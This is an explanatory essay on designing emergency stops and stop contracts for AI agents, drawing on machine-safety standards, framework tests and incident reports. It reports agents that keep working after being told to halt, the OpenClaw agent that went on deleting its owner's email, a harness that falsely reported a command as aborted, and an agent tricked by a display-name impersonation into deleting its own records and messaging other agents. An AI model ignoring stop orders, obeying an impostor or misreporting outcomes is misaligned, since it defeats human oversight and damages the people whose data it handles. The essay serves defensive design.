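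The word matters because an agent's screen may offer several kinds of stop. Chat programs commonly have a small square that ends the current reply, and people who know it may assume that it ends everything. "Stop all agent work" is clearer than "Stop" or "Cancel", provided that it is true. (Colour and size serve people. Whether the model itself notices a message telling it to stop is a separate problem.)

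A stop button must also not look usable when it isn't. Some machines have detachable or wireless control panels, and a person in an emergency could grab one that has lost its connection. DGUV's *IFA position on active and inactive emergency stop devices* explains that ISO 13850 requires measures against this confusion, such as a button that lights up red only while it is active. DGUV concludes that the lighting is then also a safety function and must meet the same kind of technical requirements.

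If the network fails or the laptop wakes from sleep, a web page may go on showing a bright red stop button that sends nothing. The page should check its connection about once a second and keep the button red only if it has received a recent answer. Otherwise, it should turn the button grey and show another way to stop the agent. If the button turns grey only after an error message, it will stay red on a frozen page.

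### One action, without a question

ISO's rule that a single action must be enough also affects the choice of device. According to ISO's summary, the devices listed in the 2006 edition, since replaced, included mushroom-shaped buttons, ropes, bars, handles and sometimes foot pedals, all of which work with a rough, hurried movement. On a screen, the equivalent is one click or tap on a large target. A keyboard shortcut is a useful addition for people who know it, but a typed command is a poor main control because a frightened person can misspell it.

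Holding a button down also counts as one action, but it works only if people know how long to hold it. Many computers and phones force a shutdown only after someone holds the power button for several seconds. Someone who doesn't know this presses briefly, sees no reaction, presses again and concludes that the button is broken. In the example, the agent would change 6 more records during a three-second hold if it were making ordinary corrections, and 150 more during a bulk change, even if the employee held the button correctly the first time.

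Confirmation questions cause a similar delay and can make the employee doubt the decision. With a prompt such as "Are you sure you want to stop? Unsaved work may be lost", the employee has to weigh the consequences during the emergency, which ISO wants the designer to have done beforehand. The program can instead stop the agent at once and then show a page with who stopped it, what it was doing and how to restart it. This avoids delaying a necessary stop, and an employee who pressed by mistake loses only a little time.

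Any extra steps belong in the restart. For machines, ISO requires the instructions to tell people to inspect the machine before resetting the stop. For the records agent, someone could have to review the last 20 changes before the restart button becomes available. The restart button should also be in a different place on the page from the stop button. If the stop button turns into "Resume" after the first press, an anxious employee who clicks twice will stop the agent and start it again.

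### When the main screen is unavailable

The main screen is most likely to fail when the agent is misbehaving. An agent that produces thousands of lines of output can freeze the page that displays them, and Knight's monitoring screen fell behind when trading was heaviest. A stop button on a frozen page is useless even if the rest of the stop system is working. The company therefore needs a second way to send the stop command, one that does not depend on the same browser and preferably not on the same computer.

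A phone is an obvious place for the control, as seven of the twelve people Pu and colleagues interviewed were sometimes already on their phones while they waited. But reaching a control there usually means unlocking the phone, opening an app, entering a password, waiting for a code and finding the right agent. If this takes 30 seconds, the employee has 15 left to notice the swapped addresses and decide. A notification with a stop button, shown whenever the agent starts, would remove most of these steps. The designer can require a swipe instead of a tap to prevent accidental stops in a pocket.

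Phones lose signal and run out of power, so a phone is a poor choice as the only control. In an office, a physical button on the wall or desk may be better, because it is always in the same place and visitors can recognise it. Like the button on the web page, it has to report a broken connection. If these controls fail, the employee needs the phone number of someone who can cut off the agent's access, written somewhere other than on the screen, which may be frozen.

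### Who may press it

How many people should be allowed to use a stop depends largely on whether stopping can do harm. Anyone may stop an escalator. In a chemical plant, an abrupt halt can release heat or pressure that the running process controls, so US rules leave emergency shutdowns to qualified operators. Perez points out that the first person to see the danger may therefore not be allowed to shut the plant down. California partly addressed this problem after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery by requiring refineries to give every employee the authority to recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge the authority to order one.

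Stopping the records agent is harmless once its designer has dealt with half-finished changes, so the company can let every employee who sees customer records press the button. Requiring them to ask the agent's owner first would use up the 45 seconds. Some agents need a stop that even more people can use. Perez imagines an agent that overheats a connected oven when the only person in the house is a child without an account. A switch on the oven would let the child turn it off without logging in.

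The opposite danger is that the wrong person can use the stop. Perez recounts a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights on the orders of a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. Much of that damage was possible because the same channel accepted every kind of order. If a stop command can only stop the agent, an impostor could use it to interrupt the work but not to take it over. The company can therefore let many people stop the agent while restricting who can restart it.

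A software stop can also be easier to trace than an escalator's stop button. When anyone present can press a button, it may be impossible to find out afterwards who did, as Perez observes. A program can record which account or device sent each stop command without making the person wait. This discourages pranks and lets the company ask the person what they saw.

### Accidental and unnecessary stops

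A stop that is easy to use is also easy to trigger by mistake. This matters on an escalator because an emergency stop is immediate and can throw riders off balance. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. It ordered prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider. London instead has a fine for people who activate an emergency system without reasonable cause.

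ISO addresses accidental presses through the device's shape and position, such as a collar that keeps a passing elbow off the button. This prevents accidents without adding a step for someone who means to press. On a screen, leaving empty space around the button and keeping it away from frequently used controls, such as "Send", has the same effect. A confirmation question also prevents accidents, but it delays the stop in every real emergency.

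The remaining false stops matter less if restarting is cheap. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs the company c minutes of staff time, and failing to stop a real fault costs L minutes. If p is the probability that the fault is real, pressing the button is worthwhile whenever

p × L > c, or p > c ÷ L

Repairing a hundred swapped addresses might take an eight-hour day, or 480 minutes. If checking and restarting the agent takes 10 minutes, the employee should press the button if the chance that something is wrong is above about 2%. If the agent loses its place and a restart takes two hours, the threshold rises to 25%, and an employee with a vague suspicion has a reason to wait. Faster restarts therefore make it reasonable to stop sooner. A list of completed corrections would be enough for the records agent to resume where it left off.

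The calculation assumes that pressing the button prevents the whole loss and that the two costs do not affect each other, but both assumptions can be wrong. A transfer stopped halfway may take longer to clear up than the suspected fault would have. Frequent false stops may also lead people to restart the agent without checking it, or persuade a manager to hide the button. Even if restarting is easy, it must not be automatic, because an agent that resumes by itself after ten minutes will do so even when the fault is real.

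For agents whose work can't tolerate a sudden halt, the designer can offer a milder control for doubtful cases. Escalators in Washington had a "glide stop" for non-emergency halts, which slowed the steps gently to a stop within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres). A pause button could do the same for the records agent, letting the workers finish their current records while the employee takes a closer look. The pause button has to look clearly different from the emergency stop, and an employee who can't decide between them should press the emergency stop.

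### Showing whether the stop has worked

People expect a reaction when they press a button. According to the usual guidelines for computer programs, which Pu and colleagues cite, people can wait about one second without losing their train of thought and about ten seconds before their attention wanders. The software in the example has 5 seconds to end the agent's changes. If the screen shows nothing during that time, the employee may press again, try another control or assume that the stop has failed. If it immediately shows "Stopped", as Joshi's harness in effect reported to the model, the employee may walk away while records are still changing.

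The display therefore needs separate messages for a stop that someone has requested and one that the system has confirmed.

| Message | Meaning | What the employee does |
|---|---|---|
| Stop requested at 10:02:14 | The command has left the page and reached the system that carries it out. Records may still be changing. | Waits up to 5 seconds. |
| Stop confirmed at 10:02:17. 6 records changed after the request. | All four workers have halted, and the database has no change from them still in progress. | Starts checking the records. |
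| Stop not confirmed. 3 of 4 workers have halted. | The 5 seconds are over, and one worker may still be changing records. | Calls the database administrator to cut off the agent's access. |

"Stop requested" should appear only when the receiving system has acknowledged the command. If the page displays it as soon as the employee clicks, a disconnected page will show the same message as a working one. The harness can report that it has stopped sending commands, but only the database can report whether it is still carrying one out, so "Stop confirmed" must also depend on a response from the database.

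The message for an unconfirmed stop is the only one of the three that requires immediate action, so it should be the most conspicuous, with a sound if the employee may have looked away. It should appear automatically when the 5 seconds are over. A worker that has lost its connection cannot report its own failure, so a program that waits for that report may wait indefinitely.

Once the stop is confirmed, the employee needs to know what the agent did. In a similar situation, Sidekick keeps the agent paused while it plays back a summary of the completed actions with pictures. Participants in the study by Chang and colleagues found this more helpful than text alone. After an emergency stop, the records agent could show its changes in the same way, starting with the most recent, but it should stay halted when the playback ends.

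## Writing down what a stop command covers

A stop contract is a written statement of what a stop command covers, whom it binds, when it takes effect and how it ends. The company in the example needs one before its page can show "Stop confirmed", because the contract specifies which workers, jobs and database commands the program must check before displaying that message. Without a contract, the employee who presses the button and the developer who built it may expect it to stop different things.

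Manuals for agent software rarely specify what a stop command covers. Khan found that frameworks' names and documentation suggest a stronger stop than the software provides, and that no supplier guarantees that stronger stop in a formal specification. The manual for LangGraph, one of the frameworks, describes a function to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input". The graph is the whole network of steps, so a reader would expect everything to wait, but the function pauses only one branch while others in the same step continue. Khan found no manual that mentions this.

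### Listing what has to stop

The safest definition of a stop command covers everything the agent has started, directly or indirectly, except for listed items. A definition that instead lists what to stop goes out of date whenever a developer adds a tool, and anything missing from the list keeps running. If someone forgets to list an exception, that item stops and somebody soon notices.

The developers still have to find each kind of leftover work and know how to end it.

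| Leftover work | How it can outlast a stop | What the contract should require |
|---|---|---|
| Running commands | The harness stops waiting, but the command continues. | End the command where it runs, for example on the database server. |
| Sub-agents | They run as separate programs and miss the signal. | Stop all of them, including any that they started themselves. |
| Queued messages | The harness stores them and delivers them later. | Leave them undelivered. |
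| Scheduled jobs | A timer starts a new run. | Switch off the timers that the agent set and those that start it. |
| Retries | A program waits after a network error, then sends the request again. | Cancel the wait and the request. |
| Credentials | Another program has a copy of the agent's password or key. | Revoke the key itself, so that every copy stops working. |
| Other copies of the agent | They run on other computers. | State which copies the stop covers. |

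In 15 of 88 single-task runs of Joshi's harness, processes that tools had started were still alive one second after the harness exited. Joshi did not measure how long they lasted.

Some of what remains after an emergency stop is there because of sensible design. Joshi requires messages that arrive during a run to survive a restart of the harness, so that nothing a person typed is lost. After an emergency stop, the first of these messages could start the agent again.

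An opinion article in Gulf News points out that a provider's power over its own system does not automatically extend to versions that others operate independently. The contract should say which copies the provider can't stop. It should also include copies that people tend to forget, such as a test version on a developer's laptop that can still log in to the live database.

A stop command should have few exceptions. The log, the page that shows the stop, and the program that checks whether the stop has worked all have to keep running. Joshi allows a harness to leave background work running after a stop if the harness tells the model so. For an emergency stop, this is safe only if the work has no side effects, as with a long calculation.

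A stop can also cover too much. If two agents share a database login, revoking it halts both, and an employee may hesitate to stop one faulty agent because the other handles urgent orders. Giving each agent its own login avoids this.

### "Nothing new starts" and "nothing further lands"

A stop command can guarantee either that no new actions start or that no further changes take effect. Suppose someone stops the records agent one second into a bulk change to 2,000 records, when it has altered 50 of them. Under the first guarantee, the harness can still let the bulk change finish, which alters the other 1,950 records.

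The second promise is the one the owner of the records needs. Khan defines it as part of four clauses, one for each kind of stop that the frameworks offer:

- **B1 (approval):** no gated effect of the run takes place between the pause and the person's decision.
- **B2 (rejection):** a rejected effect never takes place.
- **B3 (resume):** each effect takes place at most once, even if the harness repeats the step that produced it.
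- **B4 (cancel or timeout):** once the caller has observed the stop, no further effect of the run lands.

A run is one execution of a task, and a gated effect is one that the operator has put under this kind of control. The caller is the person or program that asked for the stop. An effect's commit point is when it takes place. None of the frameworks Khan tested satisfies all the clauses that apply to it.

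B4 is the core of an emergency stop, but it has no time limit. Khan's clauses state only what must not happen, without requiring that anything eventually does. Since B4 applies only once the caller has observed the stop, a harness could take ten minutes to confirm it, change 1,200 more records in the meantime and still comply. The contract therefore also needs a deadline, which is 5 seconds for the records agent.

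It also has to specify when the 5 seconds begin. If they begin when the harness accepts the command, and a slow connection takes 20 seconds to deliver it, the harness can meet its deadline even though 40 records changed before the count began. Counting from the button press includes this delay.

### Joshi's stop card

Most of Joshi's paper consists of 30 cards, each about one decision that the builder of a harness has to make. Card S2 deals with stopping and sets five conditions:

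- (a) After the harness accepts a stop, no tool starts and no new request goes to the model.
- (b) The harness withdraws every open approval request.
- (c) The sub-agents stop and report who stopped them.
- (d) The harness later tells the model only what is true.
- (e) The program runs its end-of-session hooks and then exits with its stated exit code.

A hook is a small program that the harness runs at a fixed moment, for instance to save a log. An exit code is a number that shows other programs how a program ended, and 0 normally means success.

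Condition (b) prevents an approval given after a stop from taking effect. If one employee presses stop while an approval request is open on a colleague's screen, and the colleague then clicks "Allow", the action must not go ahead.

Condition (d) affects what the agent does after a restart. If the harness reports that a payment did not go through when it did, the agent may pay again. Joshi also describes the reverse error, in which the harness reports a stop to the model as "denied, do not retry" although nobody refused the action. The model may then skip a step the task needs.

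The card's test uses a scripted stand-in for the model provider, which can keep a request open for as long as the tester wants. The tester stops the agent at six stages: before a request goes out, while a reply is arriving, while an approval request is open, during a slow hook, while a tool is running, and during the wait before a retry. Joshi repeats the approval and hook stages thirty times because faults there can depend on exact timing. After each stop, the tester checks that:

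- no new tool or request has started;
- no process that the harness started is still alive;
- the model has received the right explanation;
- the hooks have run and the exit code is correct.

Joshi's harness had passed its tests for the first three conditions, but it failed the last two in the Ctrl-C runs described earlier. It reported a 30-second command as aborted, but the command kept running and completed its side effect. The program then exited with code 0, which indicates success. The harness sent no new request to the model, so it met the guarantee that nothing new starts, but this did not prevent the side effect.

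None of the card's five conditions requires a running command to end, although the test looks for live processes. A harness could truthfully tell the model "the command is still running", exit with the right code and satisfy all five. B4 adds the missing requirement, but it leaves out open approval requests, sub-agents and what the model is told afterwards. The card covers these, so a good contract uses both.

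### Six ways to interrupt an agent

Some companies put an agent under a policy engine, a program that checks the agent's actions against company rules and can intervene. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes that such an engine choose from six responses, called interruption primitives, instead of a simple yes or no. A contract has to distinguish these responses from an emergency stop because most of them let the agent continue.

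| Primitive | What it does | Is it a stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Suspends the agent until a condition is met or an optional time limit runs out, then lets it resume. | Only if it has no time limit and a person has to release it. |
| Escalate | Passes the decision to a person, a more authorised agent or another system, and waits for the answer. | No. It works like an approval gate. |
| Narrow | Lets the agent continue with fewer permissions. | No, although removing every permission to write would come close. |
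| Modify | Rewrites the agent's plan, request or result, and lets it continue. | No. |
| Defer | Holds the agent until a condition elsewhere is met, such as a security check. After a deadline, the engine decides again. | No. It can end without a person. |
| Rollback | Returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint and reverses what it has done since, where possible. | No. It makes further changes, and the agent can continue from the checkpoint. |

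Even an indefinite pause takes effect only at the next point where the engine checks the agent. Tallam identifies seven such points, from forming a plan to recording the result. The fifth, when a tool call leaves the system, is the last point where the engine can block an action without repairing its effects. A bulk change that has passed this point continues during the pause. An emergency stop therefore has to pause every worker indefinitely, end the running commands and remove the agent's access.

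Tallam gives a structural argument, not a formal proof, that no policy decision needs anything beyond these six primitives. For emergency stops, the claim seems right only if somebody specifies the details, because "pause" can also mean a suspension that ends by itself after five minutes.

### What can override a stop

Only a release by someone the contract names should end a stop. The stop should stay in force if the agent receives a later message ("please finish the last batch") or a late approval, or if a pause reaches its time limit. It should also stay in force if a manager who doesn't know about it tells the agent to carry on.

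The stop command also has to go ahead of other messages, because a stop that arrives as an ordinary chat message may wait behind ten others. Joshi compares a plain keystroke with a separate stop request that skips the queue and names the person who sent it. The request takes more work to build, but it lets the harness tell the sub-agents and the model who stopped them.

The harness then has to check for a stop often enough. If it checks only once per step, a tool can still start when a stop arrives after the check. Checking before every tool start and every model request prevents this and adds little overhead.

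### Who may send a stop command

An agent should not have to judge whether a stop command is genuine. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) documents the case, mentioned earlier, of an agent that obeyed a stranger with its owner's display name. On the chat service Discord, a researcher who was not the owner repeatedly asked the agent, Ash, for private information, and Ash refused. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris", the owner's name. In the same channel, Ash recognised the trick, because a Discord account keeps the same user ID when its display name changes.

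The researcher then opened a new private channel under the false name. Ash had no access there to the earlier conversation or its own suspicions, and accepted the name and tone as proof. It complied with orders to shut down, delete the files that held its memory, settings and records of its dealings with people, and give someone else administrative access. Several researchers had failed to impersonate the owner before one found this gap, so a few failed attempts in a company's own tests do not show that its agent is safe.

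*Agents of Chaos* suggests writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions. This helps on Discord but is harder to do for an agent that people can reach through many services, some without a reliable ID. It still depends on the model to check the ID.

Moving the check into ordinary software is better, but that software must identify users reliably. IANS Research's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026) reports that OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, kept a list of users who could control an agent but recognised them by display name, so an attacker needed to know only one trusted name. The flaw was first found in the Telegram connection and soon fixed there, but it remained in the connections to Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams. The same check therefore has to apply on every channel.

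Khan leaves this matter to whoever deploys the agent. A program that enforces every decision perfectly will also enforce a forged one.

For the records agent, each registered page, phone and wall button could hold a secret key and sign its commands with it. The receiving program checks the signature and whether that device is allowed to send the command. Each command also carries a number that the program accepts only once, so that no one can record an old release command and send it again during the next emergency. This all happens automatically, and the employee still only presses a button.

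Releasing a stop should require stronger proof than sending one, because a false release restarts a faulty agent, while a false stop of the records agent loses about ten minutes. If the company's login service fails, the system should still accept stop commands from registered devices but refuse every release.

Other agents can also cause false stops. In another test in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded Ash to follow a shared document of rules that the researcher could edit. The researcher then added a "security test day" on which Ash was to make other agents shut down, and Ash sent one of them a manipulative e-mail. A message from another agent should therefore never count as a stop command. If the company wants a monitoring program to be able to stop the agent, it can give that program its own key and list it in the contract.

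The contract should also specify what happens if nobody decides. Gulf News describes an OpenAI rule that activity triggering its most severe monitoring alerts should pause unless staff establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Stopping by default is sensible, but the waiting time has to suit the agent. In 30 minutes, the records agent would spoil 3,600 records through ordinary corrections alone.

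### Reaching a safe state

A system can be in a dangerous state even after the agent has stopped, so the contract should describe a safe state for each kind of work the agent does.

A half-finished migration is a common problem. Suppose an agent is splitting a single address field into separate fields for street and town, and it stops halfway. Programs that expect the old form can't read the converted records, and programs that expect the new form can't read the rest. Letting the agent finish would make the data consistent, but it would keep a suspect agent running. It is safer to plan the migration so that it can stop at any time, by keeping the old field until the end, converting the records in small batches and marking each batch when it is complete.

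A stop can leave the status of a payment uncertain. Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system, so stopping the agent may not cancel the payment. Staff have to find out whether the payment has gone through or is still pending and can be cancelled. Until they know, the agent's record should not show it as failed. Joshi labels a tool call interrupted by a crash "outcome unknown, check before repeating", and the same label suits one interrupted by a stop.

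#### Undoing what the agent did

Some effects can be reversed by a compensating action, such as a refund for a payment, but others, such as a sent e-mail, cannot. Tallam bases rollback on the saga pattern, which divides a long job into small transactions and pairs each with another that reverses it. Tallam proposes that companies classify every action beforehand as compensable, partly compensable or not compensable, and give explicit permission for the last kind.

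Compensating actions are themselves side effects, so they should wait until the system has confirmed the stop. A person or a small separate program should then carry them out, since the agent's judgment is in doubt.

Undoing an agent's changes can also erase newer ones. Suppose the agent swaps a customer's addresses at 10:01, the customer phones with a new delivery address at 10:20, and at 10:30 a program restores the old values, erasing the customer's correction. The program should compare each record with what the agent wrote, restore it only if they still match, and list the rest for a person to check.

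#### Orderly or instant

An orderly shutdown, like a category 1 stop on a machine, is better when interrupting the work would do more harm than the extra time, provided the program controlling the shutdown is still reliable. The four workers together correct 2 records a second, so each needs about 2 seconds per record. Letting them finish their current records adds at most four changes and fits within the 5 seconds. A bulk change could need another 40 seconds, so the database has to interrupt it.

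If an intruder may have taken over the agent or its harness, an instant cut-off is better because the intruder could use the time a gradual shutdown takes. Emergency controls may also need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the computers running their models, according to a Gulf News report on August 2026 guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

#### Keeping the evidence

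Investigators need the agent's instructions, its tool calls and their results, the old and new values of every changed record, and a list of what was under way when the stop arrived. An instant stop can destroy anything that exists only in memory. Joshi therefore requires the harness to log each call with side effects before the tool starts, and each result before showing it. After an abrupt stop, the log may contain a call without a result, but it still contains the call behind every side effect.

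Joshi's harness hands each log entry to the operating system without waiting for it to be written to disk. The entry survives if someone kills the harness, but a power cut can erase it. The log should also be kept where the agent can't access it, because one agent, Ash, deleted its own records on a stranger's orders.

### Keeping the stop in force through restarts

A stop has to survive restarts because programs often restart without anyone deciding they should. Many servers automatically relaunch a program that has died, whether it crashed or someone stopped it deliberately. If the harness stores the stop only in memory, killing the harness also erases the stop, and the relaunched agent resumes its work.

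The system should therefore record the stop outside the harness before it acknowledges the command. Each time the harness starts, it reads this record before sending its first request to the model, and it stays stopped if it can't read the record. The server's ordinary backup must not include the record, because restoring a backup from before the stop would replace the record with an older one that lacks the stop. In Khan's proposed repair for the frameworks, a separate program logs its decisions and rebuilds its list of cancelled runs from the log after a crash.

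Releasing the stop and restarting the agent should be separate actions, as ISO requires for machines. Gulf News recommends that, before releasing the stop, operators check unfinished transactions, correct records and find out whether scheduled work is still active. It also advises deciding in advance who may approve a restart. If two people have stopped the agent for different reasons, such as wrong addresses and a suspected intruder, resolving one problem should leave the other stop in force.

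An hourly job that missed twelve runs during the stop should not run twelve times in a row after the release. Approvals given before the stop should no longer be valid, because the person who gave them did not know about the fault. If the agent repeats a request whose outcome was unknown, it should use the same identifying number so that the receiving system can detect a duplicate, as B3 requires.

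### The contract for the records agent

The company in the example could write its contract as follows.

| Clause | Text |
|---|---|
| What stops | The agent, its four workers and everything they have started, on every computer. This includes test copies that can write to the live database. |
| Exceptions | The log, the stop page and the program that checks the database. |
| Waiting work | Queued messages stay undelivered. Retries and open approval requests lapse. Timers that start the agent are off. |
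| Who may stop it | Every employee who can see customer records, from any registered page, phone or wall button. Chat messages and messages from other agents do not count. |
| Proof | The device signs the command. The employee answers no question and enters no password. |
| Time limit | The last change lands within 5 seconds of the press. |
| Work in hand | Each worker completes or undoes its current record. The database breaks off any bulk change. |
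| Access | The agent loses its login once the work in hand is over, and in any case early enough for the database to end remaining commands within the 5 seconds. |
| If the stop fails | The page shows "Stop not confirmed", and the employee calls the database administrator. |
| Override | None. Only a release ends the stop. |
| Safe state | No change is in progress. The log holds the old and new values of every changed record. The invoice run skips the records under suspicion until someone has checked them. |
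| Release | The owner of the records or a named deputy logs in, reviews the last 20 changes and releases the stop. Starting the agent is a separate action. |
| Restarts | The stop stays in force through crashes, updates and restored backups. If the harness cannot read the stop record, it does not start. |
| Known gap | A bulk change can alter 250 records in 5 seconds, and the owner can tolerate only 100. The company must guard against this by other means. |

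Suppose the agent starts swapping addresses during ordinary corrections, and an employee presses the button 45 seconds later, at 10:02:14. By then, 90 records are wrong. The page confirms the stop at 10:02:17, after 6 more changes, and the total of 96 is just within the owner's limit. The six o'clock invoice run skips these customers unless staff have checked their records by then. A separate program restores all but one of the addresses from the log. The remaining customer has phoned in the meantime with a new address, so an employee corrects that record by hand.

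## Enforcing the stop outside the model

The contract for the records agent requires the last change to take effect within 5 seconds of the button press. The simplest way to try to meet this limit is to send the model a message telling it to stop, but Perez points out that an instruction, however firmly worded, is only one of the things that influence what a model does.

### Asking a running agent to stop

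*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* measured how often models comply with a signal that a server can send to an agent. The signal consists of one line in a fixed format and a short explanation. Compliance is voluntary, as it is with robots.txt, the file a website uses to ask search engines to leave parts of it alone. One form of the signal is a request not to start work on the server. Another, the halt, is a request for an agent already working there to issue no more commands, report what it has done and return control to its operator, even if the task is unfinished.

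In the main halt experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini checked a server's health. They had to report its disk space, memory, load and busiest programs, and could only read data. After the first or second command, the agent received the halt either at the end of the command's output or as a message in the conversation.

| Where the halt appeared | Agent mentioned it | Agent stopped |
|---|---|---|
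| In the output of a command | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| In the conversation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

On average, the agents ran about 2.5 more commands after the halt, roughly the rest of the health check. Those that received the halt in the conversation tended to finish the work and then mention in their report that someone had asked them to stop. Making the halt more noticeable therefore helped the agents notice it but had no effect on whether they stopped.

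The experiment counts any further command as a failure, so it can't distinguish an agent that ignores the halt from one that is winding down. Two more read-only commands do no harm on a server, but the distinction hardly matters for an emergency stop, because an agent that finishes swapping addresses before it stops does as much damage as one that ignores the halt.

The result also depends on the model. In a repeat of the test with the halt in the command output, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials, while GPT-4o mini again stopped in none. With so few trials, Gemini's true rate could be from about 56% to 94%.

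Models comply more readily when the server asks them not to begin. Four models withdrew in 66 of 80 trials. GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each withdrew in all 20 of their trials, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. A fifth model, Llama 3.3 70B, registered the notice in 3 of its 20 trials and never withdrew. In a smaller test, GPT-4o went ahead in 4 of 5 trials when its instructions claimed that the owner had authorised the work. A request to slow down made no measurable difference. In 100 trials where the server sent a warning but still allowed the agent to continue, no agent passed the warning on.

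#### Letting the harness act on the message

The last experiment compared voluntary stopping with an interceptor, part of the harness that searches every tool result for the halt line and ends the agent's loop if the line appears. The experiment used simulated tools and six models: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

When the models had to decide whether to stop, they did so in 28 of 120 trials. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its trials, and each of the other five models stopped in at most 5 of 20. The agents in these trials carried out 195 more actions after the halt. With the interceptor, the agents stopped in all 120 trials. The design guarantees this result, because the model gets no further turn once the interceptor finds the halt. The trials do show that the interceptor worked with six real models and never stopped an agent by mistake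 in 60 trials without a halt.

The interceptor checks for the halt command only in tool results, so it may detect the command too late. If the records agent has just started a 40-second bulk change, there may be no result until all 2,000 records have changed. For an emergency stop, the harness should therefore receive the command over a separate connection that it checks while tools are running. This also prevents a stranger from stopping the agent by planting the halt line in a document that the agent reads.

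These figures come from a single-author preprint that used small samples and mostly old models, such as GPT-4o from 2024. Newer models may behave differently, but there is no reason to assume that they comply more often, since Claude Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, was among the five that rarely stopped. A company that relies on a model's compliance would have to test it again whenever the supplier replaces the model. Perez also cites controlled experiments in which models resisted interruption, so a stop should not depend on the model's compliance.

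### The e-mail agent that kept deleting

In February 2026, an AI agent kept deleting its owner's e-mail after she told it by chat to stop. The owner, Summer Yue, directs work on AI safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. She had connected OpenClaw to her inbox and told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages in bulk. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of her ordering it to stop by instant message. She sent these orders from her phone and the agent ignored them, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote in a post that PC Gamer reproduces.

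The story comes from Yue's own account and screenshots. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of e-mails. Yue had tried the agent on a small test inbox before using it on her real one. She believes the real inbox's larger size triggered compaction, in which the harness shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more. This could explain why the agent lost the instruction to confirm first, but not why it did not follow the later orders. The model may have read them and carried on, or they may have reached it too late.

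The next version of OpenClaw expanded the list of stop phrases that its harness recognises. The release notes, dated the day after Yue's post, list additions including "please stop", "do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" (OpenClaw, 2026). When one of these phrases arrives, the harness aborts the task without involving the model.

Stopping by chat is still unreliable because the stop phrase has to be the whole message. OpenClaw's *FAQ* explains that, by default, any other message sent during a task goes to the model at the next opportunity as guidance for the work in progress. "Stop deleting my e-mails" would apparently count as guidance. One optional setting makes any new message abort the current task, but the agent then starts working on that message. To end commands running in the background, the user has to ask the agent, which again depends on the model. A stop button avoids all of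 these problems except the one with background commands, and users don't have to remember the right words.

### How an action slips through an approval pause

Controls in the harness do not depend on the model's cooperation, but they have faults. Khan tested the pauses, cancellations and timeouts in six agent frameworks. The most serious fault, described earlier, is what Khan calls the sibling leak, in which a second action goes ahead during an approval pause.

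Suppose the records agent makes two tool calls in one step. One requests a bulk change, which needs approval, and the other e-mails the affected customers to say their addresses have been corrected.

1. The harness starts both calls at once, each in its own branch.
2. The branch with the bulk change reaches the approval gate and suspends itself.
3. The other branch keeps running and sends the e-mails.
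4. The step ends, and the page shows that the agent is waiting for approval.
5. An employee sees that the addresses are wrong and clicks "Reject". The bulk change never happens, but the customers already have the e-mails.

The employee can't prevent this by reacting faster, because the e-mails go out before the page lets them reject anything. Khan varied the pause from zero to two seconds, and in LangGraph the second action got through in all 20 runs at each setting. In a demonstration, a real web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before the rejection, which a script sent without any human delay.

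To find out which actions get through, Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph. Each had three to eight tasks, one approval gate, and one to three actions with side effects.

| Position of the action | Took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| In the same step as the approval gate, on a parallel branch | 577 of 577 |
| On a parallel branch, but in a later step | 0 of 331 |
| After the approval gate on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

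The pause stops the harness from starting another step but does not interrupt the current one. A LangGraph developer can keep actions with side effects from running despite the pause by never putting them in the same step as an approval gate. This is possible when a person lays out the workflow, but much harder when a model decides which calls to combine.

An emergency stop built on such a pause would have the same fault. If it suspended only the worker that received the command, the other three could finish whatever they had started in the same step.

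### Repeated, cancelled and timed-out actions

Khan also found that some frameworks repeat an action when they resume after a pause. LangGraph resumes by running the interrupted task again from the beginning, so a task that sent an e-mail before asking for approval sends it again. Frameworks that save the results of finished work avoid this, but saving can also go wrong. Khan reported one case in which LangGraph could save its progress in the wrong order, so that after a crash one computer repeated an action but another did not.

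Cancelled calls can still take effect because the harness often cannot interrupt a tool. Many tools run in a worker thread, which runs alongside the rest of the program. When someone cancels the task, the harness stops waiting for the thread and reports the cancellation, but the thread still completes its side effect. In Python, a tool written as a cooperative task regularly hands control back to the program, which can then end it. JavaScript has no equivalent way to interrupt a cooperative task, so in LangGraph.js even tools written this way completed their work after the cancellation.

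A tool is easier to stop if it runs as a separate process. Joshi describes killing a tool's whole group of processes, which is clean but loses any partial work. One of Joshi's stop tests failed once in ten runs for no reason that Joshi could find, so a developer can't assume that a stop will always work because it worked once.

A timeout has the same weakness as a cancellation if it only ends the caller's wait while the tool keeps running. The frameworks differed more on timeouts than on anything else. The OpenAI Agents SDK doesn't allow a time limit on a tool that it can't interrupt, so the developer at least learns of the problem. CrewAI accepts the limit, but keeps the caller waiting until the tool has finished and only then reports that time ran out.

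| Framework | Action during an approval pause | Action repeated on resuming | Action after cancellation | Action after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, in a thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, in a thread | Yes |
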